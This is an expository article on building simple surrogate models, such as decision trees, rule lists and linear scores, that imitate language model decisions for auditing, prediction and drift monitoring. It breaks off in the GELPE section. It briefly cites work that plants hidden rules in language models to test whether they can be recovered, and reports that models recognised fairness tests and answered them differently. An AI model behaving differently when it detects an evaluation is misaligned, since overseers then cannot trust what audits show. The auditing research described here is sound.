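# Simple Surrogate Models of Language Model Decisions: Building, Testing and Using Them for Monitoring

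## What a surrogate of a language model's decisions is

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the decisions of a complicated one. The complicated model is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read as a set of rules. The surrogate is simple enough for a person to follow on paper, or at least small enough to run with little computing power. To build one, an analyst collects inputs, records what the complicated model does with each, and fits the simple model to those records rather than to the correct answers.

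Large language models, neural networks that take in text and produce text, are natural candidates for surrogates. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) points out that the interfaces to most widely deployed models reveal at most the probabilities of a few likely next words. An outsider cannot inspect the parameters but can log the inputs and outputs.

A *surrogate* is a simpler model trained on a language model's answers to reproduce its decisions. The language model being imitated is the *target model*. Its *policy* is the mapping it follows in a given use from inputs to decisions, or to probabilities of decisions. One model can have many policies because different instructions give it different tasks. The target model's *operating distribution* is the mix of inputs it receives in real use.

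In a hypothetical example, a language model handles 100,000 refund requests a month and escalates 4,000 of them to a human. Language models sometimes answer the same input differently on different calls, so the model's "decision" on a request means its most frequent answer over repeated calls. An analyst trains a decision tree of depth four on these decisions, and the tree agrees with the model on 97% of requests. The tree could still miss many of the escalations, because they make up only 4% of requests.

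### Trees, rule lists and scores

A decision tree is a flow chart of questions. The first question in the refund tree might be "Does the request contain a legal threat?" If the answer is yes, the next question might be about the amount, and if it is no, about earlier refunds. Each path ends in a leaf, which gives the decision to escalate or not. In a tree of depth four, each request passes through at most four questions, so a tree of yes-or-no questions has at most sixteen leaves and fits on a page.

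A rule list is a series of conditions checked in order, such as: if the request contains a legal threat, escalate; otherwise, if the amount is large and the receipt is missing, escalate; otherwise, don't. The first condition that holds determines the decision, and a default applies if none does. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, count rule lists and trees among the models that people can understand as long as they are small.

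A linear score adds or subtracts points for each feature. A legal threat might add many points, a large amount might add a few, and a long record as a customer might subtract some. A total above a threshold means escalation. In a plain linear score, each feature counts for the same number of points whatever the other features are, so the amount can't matter only when there is no legal threat, as it can in a tree.

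Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, fitted such scores to real language models. They gave four families of models, each in two settings, pairs of options to choose between, such as two drugs or two software packages. Four attributes, each at a low, medium or high level, described every option. The surrogate was a logistic regression, a linear score whose total converts into a probability:

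log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

Here p is the probability that the model picks option A, each d is the difference between the two options on one attribute (from −2 to 2), and each b is the fitted weight for that attribute. The scores matched the models' choices 80.4% of the time on choices held back from the fitting. A rule that weighted all four attributes equally was about 11% less accurate, so the fitted weights contain information about each model's priorities. However, the choices were stylised and the attributes were supplied in advance. A refund request arrives as free text, and someone has to turn it into features before a tree or a score can use it. A small language model can serve as a surrogate without that step, but it is itself hard to interpret.

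### Fidelity and accuracy

*Fidelity* is how often, or how closely, the surrogate's output matches the target model's, whether or not either is correct. For decisions it is a simple share:

fidelity = (test inputs on which surrogate and target agree) / (all test inputs)

One minus that share is the *disagreement rate*. For probabilities, analysts usually report how much of the variation in the target's output the surrogate reproduces. Accuracy is calculated the same way as fidelity, but it compares the surrogate's answers with the right answers instead of the target's. The 97% in the refund example is a fidelity, so it doesn't show whether the 4,000 escalated requests should have gone to a human. If the target model tended to escalate polite complaints for no good reason, a faithful surrogate would do the same, as an auditor would want.

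Psychologists encountered this distinction decades before language models, when they built surrogates of people. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, proposed describing a clinician's judgments as a weighted sum of the information in the patient's file. By 1970, according to Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), researchers were calling a judge's regression weights the judge's "model" or "policy". Goldberg took 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 patients as more or less psychotic from a personality test, fitted a regression to each psychologist's ratings, and compared both the ratings and the regressions' predictions with the actual diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses. The typical regression's predictions correlated 0.31, although it was fitted without the diagnoses. Goldberg's explanation is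 that the regression keeps the judge's strategy but removes some of the noise that off days add to the ratings. The gain is small, but it shows that an imperfect surrogate can be more accurate than the judge it imitates.

Tree surrogates of neural networks date from the mid-1990s. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, an algorithm that has a trained network classify the training examples, then generates further cases for the network to classify wherever the growing tree needs more evidence. They capped each tree at 15 internal nodes, the size of a complete tree of depth four, and measured both accuracy and fidelity on four data sets.

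| Data set | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of ordinary tree (C4.5) | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees that learned from a network did better on every data set than the C4.5 trees, which learned directly from the data. In the promoter row, the tree gave the right answer more often than it gave the network's answer. This is possible because the tree was sometimes right when the network was wrong. The task has two classes, so whenever the tree and the network differed, one of them was right. The figures imply that they differed on 14.3% of cases: the network was right on about 8.7% of all cases and the tree on about 5.7%. Craven and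 Shavlik also stressed that TREPAN needs only the network's answers to queries and would work on other opaque systems, which is why the idea carries over to language models.

But a surrogate that imitates its model well may not predict real outcomes well. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict quantities. In several cases, a high-fidelity surrogate did worse at the task than a linear model trained directly on the data.

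*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) uses the gap between fidelity and accuracy to audit risk scores, some of them proprietary. Tan and colleagues could not query the scores and had only records of the score each person or loan received and what happened afterwards. On the same records they trained two transparent models of the same type, one to mimic the score and one to predict the outcome. Where the two models differ, the score may depart from what actually happened. For COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, the models agreed on the effect of prior offences but differed on defendants aged 18 and 19, whom the mimic rated as low risk and the outcome model rated among the riskiest. The mimic also rated African Americans as higher risk than the outcomes warranted, and Tan and colleagues caution that the outcomes may themselves reflect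 past discrimination.

They also checked the method on a published score for New York police stops, which gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. The mimic recovered these weights from 126,457 records with 40 features, and gave every other feature a weight of zero. Exact recovery was possible because the true policy was itself a short linear score, which a language model's policy is unlikely to be.

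### The whole policy or one neighbourhood

The refund tree is a *global* surrogate because it covers the whole policy and gives an output for any request. A *local* surrogate imitates the target model only for inputs close to a particular one. Suppose the model escalates a request and the customer-service manager wants to know why. An analyst can make many slightly altered copies of that request, for example by removing a sentence or reducing the amount, send them all to the model, and fit a small linear model to the results. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known method of this kind, LIME, which gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The reasoning is that a simple model may approximate a complicated policy well near a single input.

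*LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent local method made for language models. It varies the importance weights of the model's stated reasons instead of the text. The target model first gives a probability for its classification and a list of weighted reasons. The method then makes small changes to the weights, sends each changed set back with the same text, records the new probabilities, and fits a linear model from weights to probabilities. Chen and colleagues caution that the fit shows which weights the model responds to but does not explain the mechanism behind the response.

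A local surrogate can closely fit a model's decisions around one request and still reveal little about the policy as a whole, because the fit may not hold for the next request. A global surrogate has to cover all requests with a limited number of questions or weights, which can make its fit less close. This trade-off can be avoided for some kinds of target. Vidal and Ferry describe "faithful" surrogates that match the original on every possible input, such as a single tree that exactly reproduces a forest of trees, though finding the smallest such tree is computationally hard. The surrogates of language models discussed here are what Vidal and Ferry call empirical, meaning that the evidence for their fidelity comes from a finite set of test inputs.

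### Describing, predicting and noticing change

What counts as a good surrogate depends on its purpose. A surrogate meant to describe a policy to people has to be short, which makes it less faithful to the original model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model and a human analyst each wrote surrogates for 32 models that predict death or disability. The language model's surrogates reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the audited models' outputs with a median of 128 terms, while the analyst's reproduced 95.9% with a median of 42. For a reader trying to understand the policy, the analyst's surrogates may well be better.

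Hoffman saw at the start a second problem with treating a surrogate as a description. Even perfect prediction would not show that the judge's mental process "has been 'discovered'", because different formulas can give identical outputs. He borrowed the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two crystals can have the same chemical composition but different structures. Chlenski and colleagues found something similar among language models. They use "surrogate" more loosely, for an openly available model that stands in for a closed one without training on its answers. Across eleven models answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, the median pair shared 72% of the variation in their answers' log-odds (the logarithm of p / (1 − p), as in the formula above). When the researchers deleted sentences from the prompt one at a time, the shared variation in the resulting shifts was only 45%. Models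 that agree on an answer can depend on different parts of the text, though some of the agreement on answers arises because both models are right.

Asking the target model for its reasons is not a safe substitute for fitting a surrogate. In experiments by Freedman and Toni, the attribute a model named as most important matched the one the fitted score picked out only 61% of the time. Where the two disagreed, removing the attribute the score picked out from the prompt changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model named changed it in 36%. The surrogate therefore seems to have identified what drove the choice more reliably than the model's own answer, though it was not always right. Ras and colleagues call a surrogate's explanation a hypothesis about the original model, which seems right.

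A surrogate used to predict a decision, before or instead of calling the target model, has different requirements. Nobody has to read it, so it can be as large as its running cost allows, but it can use only information that exists before the call. This rules out some surrogates that describe decisions well. In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) planted hidden rules in language models and tried to recover them from the models' behaviour. The features were the target model's own ratings of each topic, such as how controversial it is. These features suit an investigation after the fact, but a surrogate that has to query the target model for its inputs saves little when used for prediction. LAMP has the same limitation.

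How accurate a forecast must be also depends on its purpose. The refund company can plan next month's staffing if it knows roughly how many escalations to expect, since errors in opposite directions cancel out. But if it wants to send a request straight to a human without calling the model, the forecast for that particular request has to be right. A surrogate used this way doesn't have to predict the hard cases. Vidal and Ferry describe hybrid systems in which a simple model answers inside a region where it does well and passes everything else to the complicated model.

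The remaining use is detecting *drift*, a change in the target model's decisions on the same inputs, either between versions or under one version name. An analyst can freeze the surrogate of the old version and count how often the new version's decisions differ from the surrogate's, or fit a new surrogate and compare the two. The surrogate doesn't have to explain much for either method, but it does have to be stable. If two fits to the same unchanged model give different trees, a difference between last month's tree and this month's doesn't show that the model changed. The form of the surrogate also affects how easy the comparison is. Tan and colleagues chose additive models, in which each feature contributes its own curve to the total, partly because one can subtract such models curve by curve and put a confidence interval on the difference. They saw no obvious way to do the same with two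 decision trees.

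## Choosing the decision, the inputs and the queries

Before fitting a surrogate, an analyst must choose what counts as the target model's decision, what information the surrogate receives, and which inputs to send to the target model. These choices limit the fidelity any surrogate can reach and determine what a fidelity figure means.

### From free text to a decision

A tree or a score outputs a category or a number, so the analyst has to reduce the language model's text to one of these before fitting a surrogate. In the invented refund example, the model writes the customer a reply, and the analyst records only whether the model escalated the request. A reply that refuses the refund outright and one that promises it as soon as the customer finds the receipt both count as "not escalated", so a surrogate trained on this label can't predict which of the two the model will write. More detailed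 labels would keep the difference but leave fewer examples of each.

The easiest way to get a label is to tell the model to finish with one and let a program extract it. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), which asked language models which of two texts was better, the program could not read about 24% of one model's verdicts. Ayyagari attributes this to the model sometimes repeating itself until it hit the length limit. Forcing the output into fixed fields removed almost all of the failures. It is safer to keep "no readable answer" as a category, because silently dropping these answers leaves the surrogate with no data on the inputs where the target model breaks down.

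A score keeps more information than a decision. A model might escalate one request with probability 0.51 and another with probability 0.99, and recording only "escalate" for both hides the difference. Some interfaces reveal the probabilities of the most likely next words, so the analyst can read off the probability of a one-word decision. Chlenski and colleagues designed some of their fidelity measures to need only these probabilities. If the interface doesn't reveal them, the analyst can repeat the call and count how often each answer appears, or ask the model to state a number.

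Stated numbers and forced choices can lead to different conclusions about the same policy. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of texts 50 times each, and also score every text separately out of ten. The average gap in scores was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, too small to distinguish from chance, yet the models often picked a winner when they had to compare. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices exaggerate weak preferences. But the texts averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten, so the scores may have been too close to the maximum to show a real preference.

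### The noise ceiling

If the target model gives different answers to the same input, no surrogate that always gives one answer per input can match it every time. Let p(a | x) be the probability that the target gives answer a to input x, and let s(x) be the surrogate's answer. The chance that the surrogate matches a fresh call on x is p(s(x) | x), which is at most the probability of the target's most likely answer. Averaging over the operating distribution gives

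fidelity = average of p(s(x) | x) ≤ average of maxₐ p(a | x)

The right-hand side is the *noise ceiling*. Suppose that for 90% of inputs, a model gives the same answer every time the input is repeated, and that for each of the other 10%, it gives its most common answer 60% of the time. The ceiling is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, so a surrogate with 95% fidelity can improve by at most one percentage point.

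The ceiling applies to comparisons with single calls. The 97% in the refund example compares the tree with the model's most frequent answers, which a perfect surrogate could match every time. With the noise just described and two possible answers, a surrogate that matched the most frequent answer on 97% of inputs would match a single fresh call on between 93% of inputs (if all its errors fall on stable inputs) and 95.4% (if they all fall on unstable ones).

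Estimating the ceiling takes repeated calls, and using only a few gives a biased estimate. If the model chooses between two answers and gives one of them 60% of the time, the ceiling is 60%, but two calls agree only 52% of the time, so the agreement rate is too low. Averaging the largest share in each pair of calls (100% if they agree, 50% if not) gives 76%, which is too high. In the earlier example, these two methods would estimate the ceiling at 95.2% and 97.6%, and the true ceiling lies between them.

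Measured noise varies widely between models. Ayyagari set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero and ran each comparison ten times. On one benchmark, pairs of runs differed on 0.13% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their ceilings are at least about 99.9% and 94.8%. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) found a similar spread among newer models. Between two runs, no results changed for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but 10.9% did for DeepSeek V4 Flash. An analyst therefore has to measure the ceiling for the particular model and task.

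The noise also comes mostly from a minority of inputs, as in the 90/10 example. In Ayyagari's first pilot, the model gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of 50 items, and pairs of runs differed 32% of the time on the other ten. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that about 80% of coding problems had the same result on all five runs, averaged over 16 models. A surrogate that disagrees with the model on a stable input has therefore made a real error, but its disagreements on borderline inputs may be mostly noise.

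Yagubyan measured the share of answers that differ from the most common one, which is one minus the ceiling. It was about 14% for both models at the default temperature, and 2.8% and 7.9% at zero. The ceilings are low partly because Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched texts. At the default temperature, it took an average of 11 calls for their majority answer to have a 95% chance of matching the majority answer from 50 calls. For the less stable half of the questions, even 50 calls were not enough. With a limited budget, it probably makes sense to use most calls for new inputs and repeat only enough randomly chosen inputs to estimate the ceiling.

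Variation between repeated calls also limits how well a deterministic surrogate can predict scores, because at best it predicts the average score for each input. In Yagubyan's data, this variation made up 44.7% of the variance in scores, so no such surrogate could have explained more than about 55% of the variance in single scores.

### What the surrogate sees

The simplest inputs are structured fields, such as the refund amount, whether there is a receipt, and the number of earlier refunds. They are easy to collect and available before the model is called, but they leave out everything the customer wrote, which further lowers the surrogate's maximum accuracy. If something in the text leads the target model to escalate 30% of the requests that share one combination of fields, a surrogate that uses only the fields can be right on at most 70% of them. The formula for the maximum is the same,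 with the fields in place of the full input x.

Using the words of the request as inputs recovers some of this information. A word list can catch "lawyer" but may miss a customer who threatens to "take this further". Alternatively, a second model can label each request for concepts such as "contains a legal threat". These labels suit trees and rule lists, but they add the labeller's mistakes to the surrogate's.

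LAMP, the local method described earlier, uses the target model's stated reasons as inputs. For each classification, Chen and colleagues collect 50 reasons over ten calls, have the model merge them into five, and try 50 random changes to the weights of those five. They discard changes so large that the relationship between the weights and the model's probabilities is likely to curve. Across four models and three tasks, the linear models reproduced 16% to 42% of the variation in the probabilities. LIME, which uses the presence or absence of words, did about as well, at 14% to 46%, but its output is harder to read.

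Those figures are modest given that the prompt instructs the model to use the reasons according to their weights. Chen and colleagues found that the fit was worst where the model was nearly certain, because changing the weights then barely moved the probability. They also had a language model rewrite the original texts, and the surrogates' predictions for the rewritten texts correlated with the target models' probabilities at 0.70 to 0.99. Part of this agreement may arise because the rewritten texts stay close to the originals. The version published in 2026, *LAMP: Extracting Local Decision Surfaces From Large Language Models*, no longer has "locally linear" in its title.

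*Self-Interpretability* (2025) tested how informative stated reasons are by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give particular weights to the attributes of options. It then estimated the weights from the models' choices with logistic regression. The models' reported weights correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the estimated ones. Together with Freedman and Toni's finding that models often misnamed their most important attribute, this suggests that stated reasons are useful for suggesting candidate inputs but are a poor substitute for measuring what affects the decision.

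### Logged and simulated queries

A random sample of logged requests follows the operating distribution, so fidelity on such a sample estimates fidelity in use. But logs contain few rare cases. In the refund example, 1,000 logged requests would include about 40 escalations. Features in a log also tend to occur together. If almost every customer who makes a legal threat also asks for a large amount, you can't tell from the log which of the two the model responds to. Sampling more of the rare requests helps only if the log contains them.

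Simulated requests solve both problems, since the analyst can write as many legal threats as needed and pair them with large and small amounts equally often. But the mix of requests is artificial, so the surrogate's fidelity on it may differ greatly from its fidelity in use. Some combinations may never occur in practice, and invented customers may not write like real ones.

Simulation can also introduce patterns by accident. Vohra and Ravikiran (*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, 2026) sent five models job applications, loan applications and emergency-room cases under names that signal race and gender. In a side test of alternative wordings, their schedule for assigning names happened to put Black names on weaker job applications. With one wording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 on a five-point scale and those with White names averaged 3.43, but the gap almost disappeared when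 they compared names on the same applications. A surrogate trained on the names but not the quality of the applications would have learned a racial penalty that the models didn't apply.

The target model may also treat an obvious test differently from real work. When asked afterwards what a request had been for, the five models described 89% of the sets of otherwise identical applications as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the sets in which the applications also varied in quality. They ranked all the otherwise identical applications equally, whether the names signalled different races or the only difference was a hobby. These queries therefore cannot show how race affects the ranking of applications that differ in other ways.

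*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) combined real and simulated material. Lukk wrote 75 templates for requests for financial help by hand, using 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns to set their length, content and choice of scenarios, then varied the names systematically. When 14 models divided $10,000 among several requests, the racial gap was $36 if the requests differed only in the name and $121 if the scenarios varied too. This method keeps some of the realism of a log while separating features that usually occur together, though 15 scenarios can't cover everything real people write. Changing one feature at a time in logged requests also combines real and simulated material, and takes less work.

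### Medical risk estimates from start to finish

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, made all of these choices explicitly. Their target was a person's percentage risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years, and their inputs were 20 established risk factors, such as age, smoking and blood pressure. They simulated 20,000 patients, drawing each factor independently, and described each patient in a sentence. They then asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for ten estimates each per patient at temperature zero, and fitted a linear regression to each model's 200,000 answers as its surrogate. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results describe systems several generations old.

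The coefficients show how differently the models weighted the same facts. Diabetes added 14.6 percentage points to the estimated risk in GPT-4's surrogate, 8.3 in Claude's and 4.9 in Gemini's. Han and colleagues highlight the waist-hip ratio, whose coefficient was about nine times larger for Claude than for GPT-4. But the ratio varies little between people, and a difference of 0.1 changes Claude's estimate by only about 0.4 percentage points.

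Han and colleagues tested the surrogates on 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, of whom 6.4% had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. GPT-4's surrogate had a C-index of 0.736, compared with 0.727 for a standard American risk equation. The C-index is roughly the share of pairs in which the person who had the event sooner also had the higher score. Han and colleagues reason that if a surrogate had predicted poorly, it would have failed to approximate its language model. But this tests the surrogate's accuracy rather than its fidelity to the model, since a surrogate that perfectly copied an inaccurate model would also predict poorly.

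The C-index also depends only on the order of the scores. GPT-4's surrogate predicted an average risk of 13.7% in a population where 6.4% had an event. Its published coefficients imply a risk of about −9% for a 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, has none of the listed conditions, and otherwise has the median measurements of low-risk participants. The choice of queries may help explain these errors. Han and colleagues made each yes-or-no factor present in half of the simulated patients, so half had diabetes, compared with 4.5% in the Biobank. Only about one in 64 had none of the six listed items of medical history, treatment and family history. Han and colleagues argue that these proportions shouldn't affect the coefficients in a large sample, but this is true only if the effects are linear and additive.

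Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how well the surrogates matched the models on cases held back from the fitting. The appendix reports how well the regressions fit the answers used to build them, and for cardiovascular risk they explained 68% to 88% of the variation. Because there were many answers and few coefficients, the fit would probably be similar for new simulated patients. It might differ for real patients, because their risk factors occur together and most of them are healthier than the simulated ones. Noise in the answers also limits the fit. For example, the appendix lists three answers for one simulated patient's risk of stroke: 14.1%, 8.2% and 5.2%.

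Simulation worked better in a second experiment, on kidney function. Doctors use age, sex and the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. An equation from 2009 also raised the estimate by 15.9% for Black patients, an adjustment that medical societies have since rejected because it can hide kidney disease. Han and colleagues simulated another 20,000 patients, added race (Black or White) to the inputs, and collected one answer per patient from each model. They fitted the logarithm of the estimate, so each coefficient acts as a multiplier. The multiplier for Black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude and 1.008 for Gemini. Claude's answers contained a larger racial adjustment than the 2009 equation, and Gemini's contained almost none. Because race varied independently of the other inputs, these results are much stronger evidence of a racial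 adjustment than a hospital's records could provide.

The models' kidney estimates clustered around particular values, while the surrogates' estimates were smooth. The average estimates were nearly equal, but this is almost automatic for a regression with an intercept. Han and colleagues count the smoothness as an advantage, and it may be one for someone who wants a usable risk formula. But it is an error in imitating the models, and it matters if a doctor acts when an estimate crosses a threshold, because the surrogate's estimate can fall on the other side of the threshold from the model's.

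### The prompt as part of the target

Changing the format of a question can change the policy a surrogate has to imitate. In Lukk's experiments, the models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some groups when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and emergency care, but none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic effect after correction for multiple tests. Their rankings allowed ties, which may explain part of the difference between the studies.

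The order of the list affected the ranking in their study. Being listed first raised the ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. Order mattered about as much as that demographic effect, but the uncertainty is too large to say it mattered more. Rewording the instructions had no detectable effect, and neither did having the model submit its answer through a software function.

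Other tasks are more sensitive to how the prompt is written. When Yagubyan reworded the comparison prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) measured the effects of format and noise separately in four small open models. Repeating the same comparison changed none of each model's 100 verdicts, but swapping the order of the two candidates changed between 19 and 47 of them. A surrogate fitted to one order could therefore be wrong about many of the same pairs in the other order, even though the measured noise ceiling on those prompts was 100%.

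A surrogate therefore describes a model together with its prompt, output format and settings. These settings include temperature. When Han and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from zero to one, the average risk predicted by its surrogate rose from 13.7% to 15.1%. Vohra and Ravikiran write that an audit "certifies the interface and wording it tests", and the same is true of a fidelity figure. If the refund company rewrites its instructions, the surrogate has a new target even though the model is the same, and the 97% has to be measured again. If the company starts sending requests in batches of ten, a request's position in the batch becomes a possible input to the surrogate.

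## Fitting decision trees and rule lists

Once an analyst has chosen the decision, the inputs and the queries, fitting a tree is routine. The standard algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), dates from 1984 and normally learns from correct answers. To fit a surrogate, the analyst replaces those answers with the target model's decisions, without changing the algorithm.

### Growing a tree

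CART starts with all the labelled inputs in one group, called a node, and looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates them by decision. It therefore needs a measure of how mixed a node is. The usual one is the Gini impurity:

G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²)

Here p₁ is the share of the node's inputs that received the first decision, and so on for all K decisions. The result is the chance that two inputs drawn at random from the node (with replacement) have different decisions. It is zero if all the decisions are the same, and with two possible decisions it is at most 0.5.

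A question sends some of the node's n inputs to a left child and the rest to a right child. The question's value is the reduction in impurity:

reduction = G(parent) − (n_left / n) × G(left) − (n_right / n) × G(right)

The algorithm tries every available question, keeps the one with the largest reduction, and repeats the search in each child.

In the invented refund example, suppose the analyst trains the tree on 10,000 logged requests, of which the model escalated 400. The impurity before any split is 1 − 0.04² − 0.96² = 0.0768. Suppose 200 requests contain a legal threat and the model escalated 120 of them. Splitting on legal threats puts these 200 requests in one child, with an impurity of 0.48, and the other 9,800, including 280 escalations, in a second child, with an impurity of 0.0555. The weighted average is 0.0640, a reduction of 0.0128. If the model escalated 200 of the 1,000 requests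 for large amounts, splitting on the amount would reduce impurity by only 0.0057, so the first split is on legal threats.

The amount question also shows why CART chooses questions by impurity instead of fidelity. In both of its children, the model escalated fewer than half of the requests, so a tree that stopped there would never predict an escalation, and its fidelity would be the same as with no question. But the question puts half of the escalations in a child with only a tenth of the requests, where a later question may isolate them.

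Without limits, the algorithm would keep splitting until every leaf was pure, learning the noise in the target's answers along with the policy. Analysts prevent this by limiting the depth of the tree or setting a minimum number of inputs per leaf. These limits can stop the tree from ever predicting a rare decision. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, required each leaf of most of their trees to hold at least 10% of the training data. In the refund example, that would be at least 1,000 requests per leaf. Since the sample has only 400 escalations, they could not be a majority in any leaf, and the tree would never predict one.

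Another option is to grow a large tree and then prune it. CART removes the splits that reduce errors least for the number of leaves they add, and the analyst can use held-out data to decide how much to prune. Each remaining leaf predicts the most common decision among the training inputs that reach it. The analyst can then write one rule per leaf by joining the answers along its path with "and".

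CART is biased towards features with many possible thresholds, because they have more chances to produce a good split by luck. A refund amount can have thousands of thresholds, while "contains a legal threat" has only one. Mairhöfer and colleagues explain that conditional inference trees reduce this bias by testing which feature is associated with the decision before choosing a threshold.

### Querying the target while the tree grows

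Every split leaves fewer inputs for the next one. The legal-threat node in the refund example has 200 requests, and after two more questions its descendants may have 50 or fewer, so the choice of the next question could easily be due to chance. When the labels are historical outcomes, the only remedy is to wait for more data, but a target model can label new inputs on demand.

Before choosing a question at a node, Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm counts the examples that reach the node. If there are too few, it generates new inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to the node, has the target label them, and chooses the question using the larger sample. For a refund tree, this might mean 500 new requests that contain a legal threat, ask for a small amount and come with a receipt. A person or a language model has to write these requests, which brings back the problems of simulated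 queries.

TREPAN also differs from CART in the order in which it grows the tree. At each step, it expands the node with the largest product of two numbers: the share of inputs that reach the node, and the share of those inputs on which the tree and the target disagree. This is sensible if the goal is average fidelity, but it gives rare cases low priority. A node that receives half of all requests and is wrong on 2% of them scores 0.01. The legal-threat node receives 2% of requests. If it predicts "escalate" for all of them, it is wrong on 40% and scores 0.008. If the tree has a limited number of nodes, TREPAN may never split the legal-threat node. An analyst who cares about legal threats can give them a higher weight.

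### Rule lists and optimal trees

Exactly one path through a tree applies to each input, so a reader can understand the rule for any path without reading the others. In a list, a rule applies only if no earlier rule did. If the third rule is "if the amount is large and the receipt is missing, escalate", it means "if neither of the first two rules applied, and the amount is large and the receipt is missing, escalate". Lists are often shorter than trees, because a rule can test several conditions at once and a single default covers all remaining inputs. A rule set has no order. When there are only two possible decisions, it predicts "escalate" if any of its rules applies.

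One way to build a list is to collect candidate rules, such as the paths of many trees, and repeatedly take the most accurate one for the inputs that no earlier rule covers. Like CART, this method is greedy, meaning that it makes the best choice at each step without checking what that choice makes possible later. For example, suppose a model escalates a request when either the receipt is missing or the customer is new, but not both. Suppose also that each condition holds for half of the requests, independently of the other. Asking about either condition alone leaves an escalation rate of 50% on both sides. Both questions therefore have a reduction of zero, and CART has no basis for choosing either, although together they determine the decision.

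Less extreme combinations of features can also be hard to recover from real language models. Sovrano planted rules in GPT and Llama models, some depending on one feature and others on several. RuleFit, which collects rules from many trees and weights them with a regression, often missed the rules with several features. Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, first estimates how much each feature matters overall, then uses the estimates to guide the search for rules. It improved on RuleFit by an average of 82% on a score for ranking the right answer first.

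Optimal-tree methods avoid greedy choices by searching over whole trees. They look for the tree that minimises

disagreements with the target + λ × number of leaves

where λ sets how many disagreements a leaf must remove to be worth adding. They don't try every tree one by one: they discard whole families of trees once they can prove that none of them beats the best one found so far. Vidal and Ferry report that several studies found gains of a few percentage points in accuracy on new data over greedy trees, and point out that the same software can fit surrogates if the target's outputs replace the true labels. CORELS does something similar for rule lists. Given a fixed collection of candidate rules, it finds the best ordered list, and it can handle hundreds of thousands of examples. But the number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so it works only with few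 features. A compromise named SPLIT optimises the top of the tree, where a bad question does the most damage, and splits greedily near the leaves.

An optimal tree is optimal only for the training sample and the features it was given.

### Exact equivalence

The strongest claim for a surrogate is that it matches its target on every input. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) proves that when the target is an ensemble of many trees that vote, finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard, whether size means depth or number of leaves. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case. Even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble is NP-hard.

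The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of the variables satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". To turn m clauses into an ensemble, one builds a small tree for each clause that votes "yes" if the clause holds, then adds m − 1 trees that always vote "no". A "yes" majority then requires every clause tree to vote "yes". The simplest possible surrogate, a single leaf that always answers "no", is therefore equivalent to the ensemble exactly when no setting satisfies all the clauses, so a fast equivalence check would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Comparing two single trees is easy, because one can go through their leaves.

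Finding the smallest single tree that matches an ensemble is hard in the worst case, but Vidal and colleagues found provably smallest trees for many real data sets. An ensemble's thresholds divide the space of inputs into boxes, and its answer is constant inside each box. Ten features with nine thresholds each give ten billion boxes, but their method avoids most of the computation. The resulting tree may still be too deep to read, because in the worst case its depth is the sum of the depths of all the trees in the ensemble.

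A language model that reads free text has no such list of boxes, so an exact check is feasible only for a task with few possible inputs. Freedman and Toni's four attributes, with three levels each, give 81 options and 3,240 pairs of options. If the model answers consistently, an analyst could send it every pair and check a surrogate on all of them, at least for that wording of the prompt.

### Rules made of words

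GELPE, which Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *From large language models to small logic programs*, introduced, turns text into features for a tree by picking out the words that seem to matter most to the target model. It has four steps:

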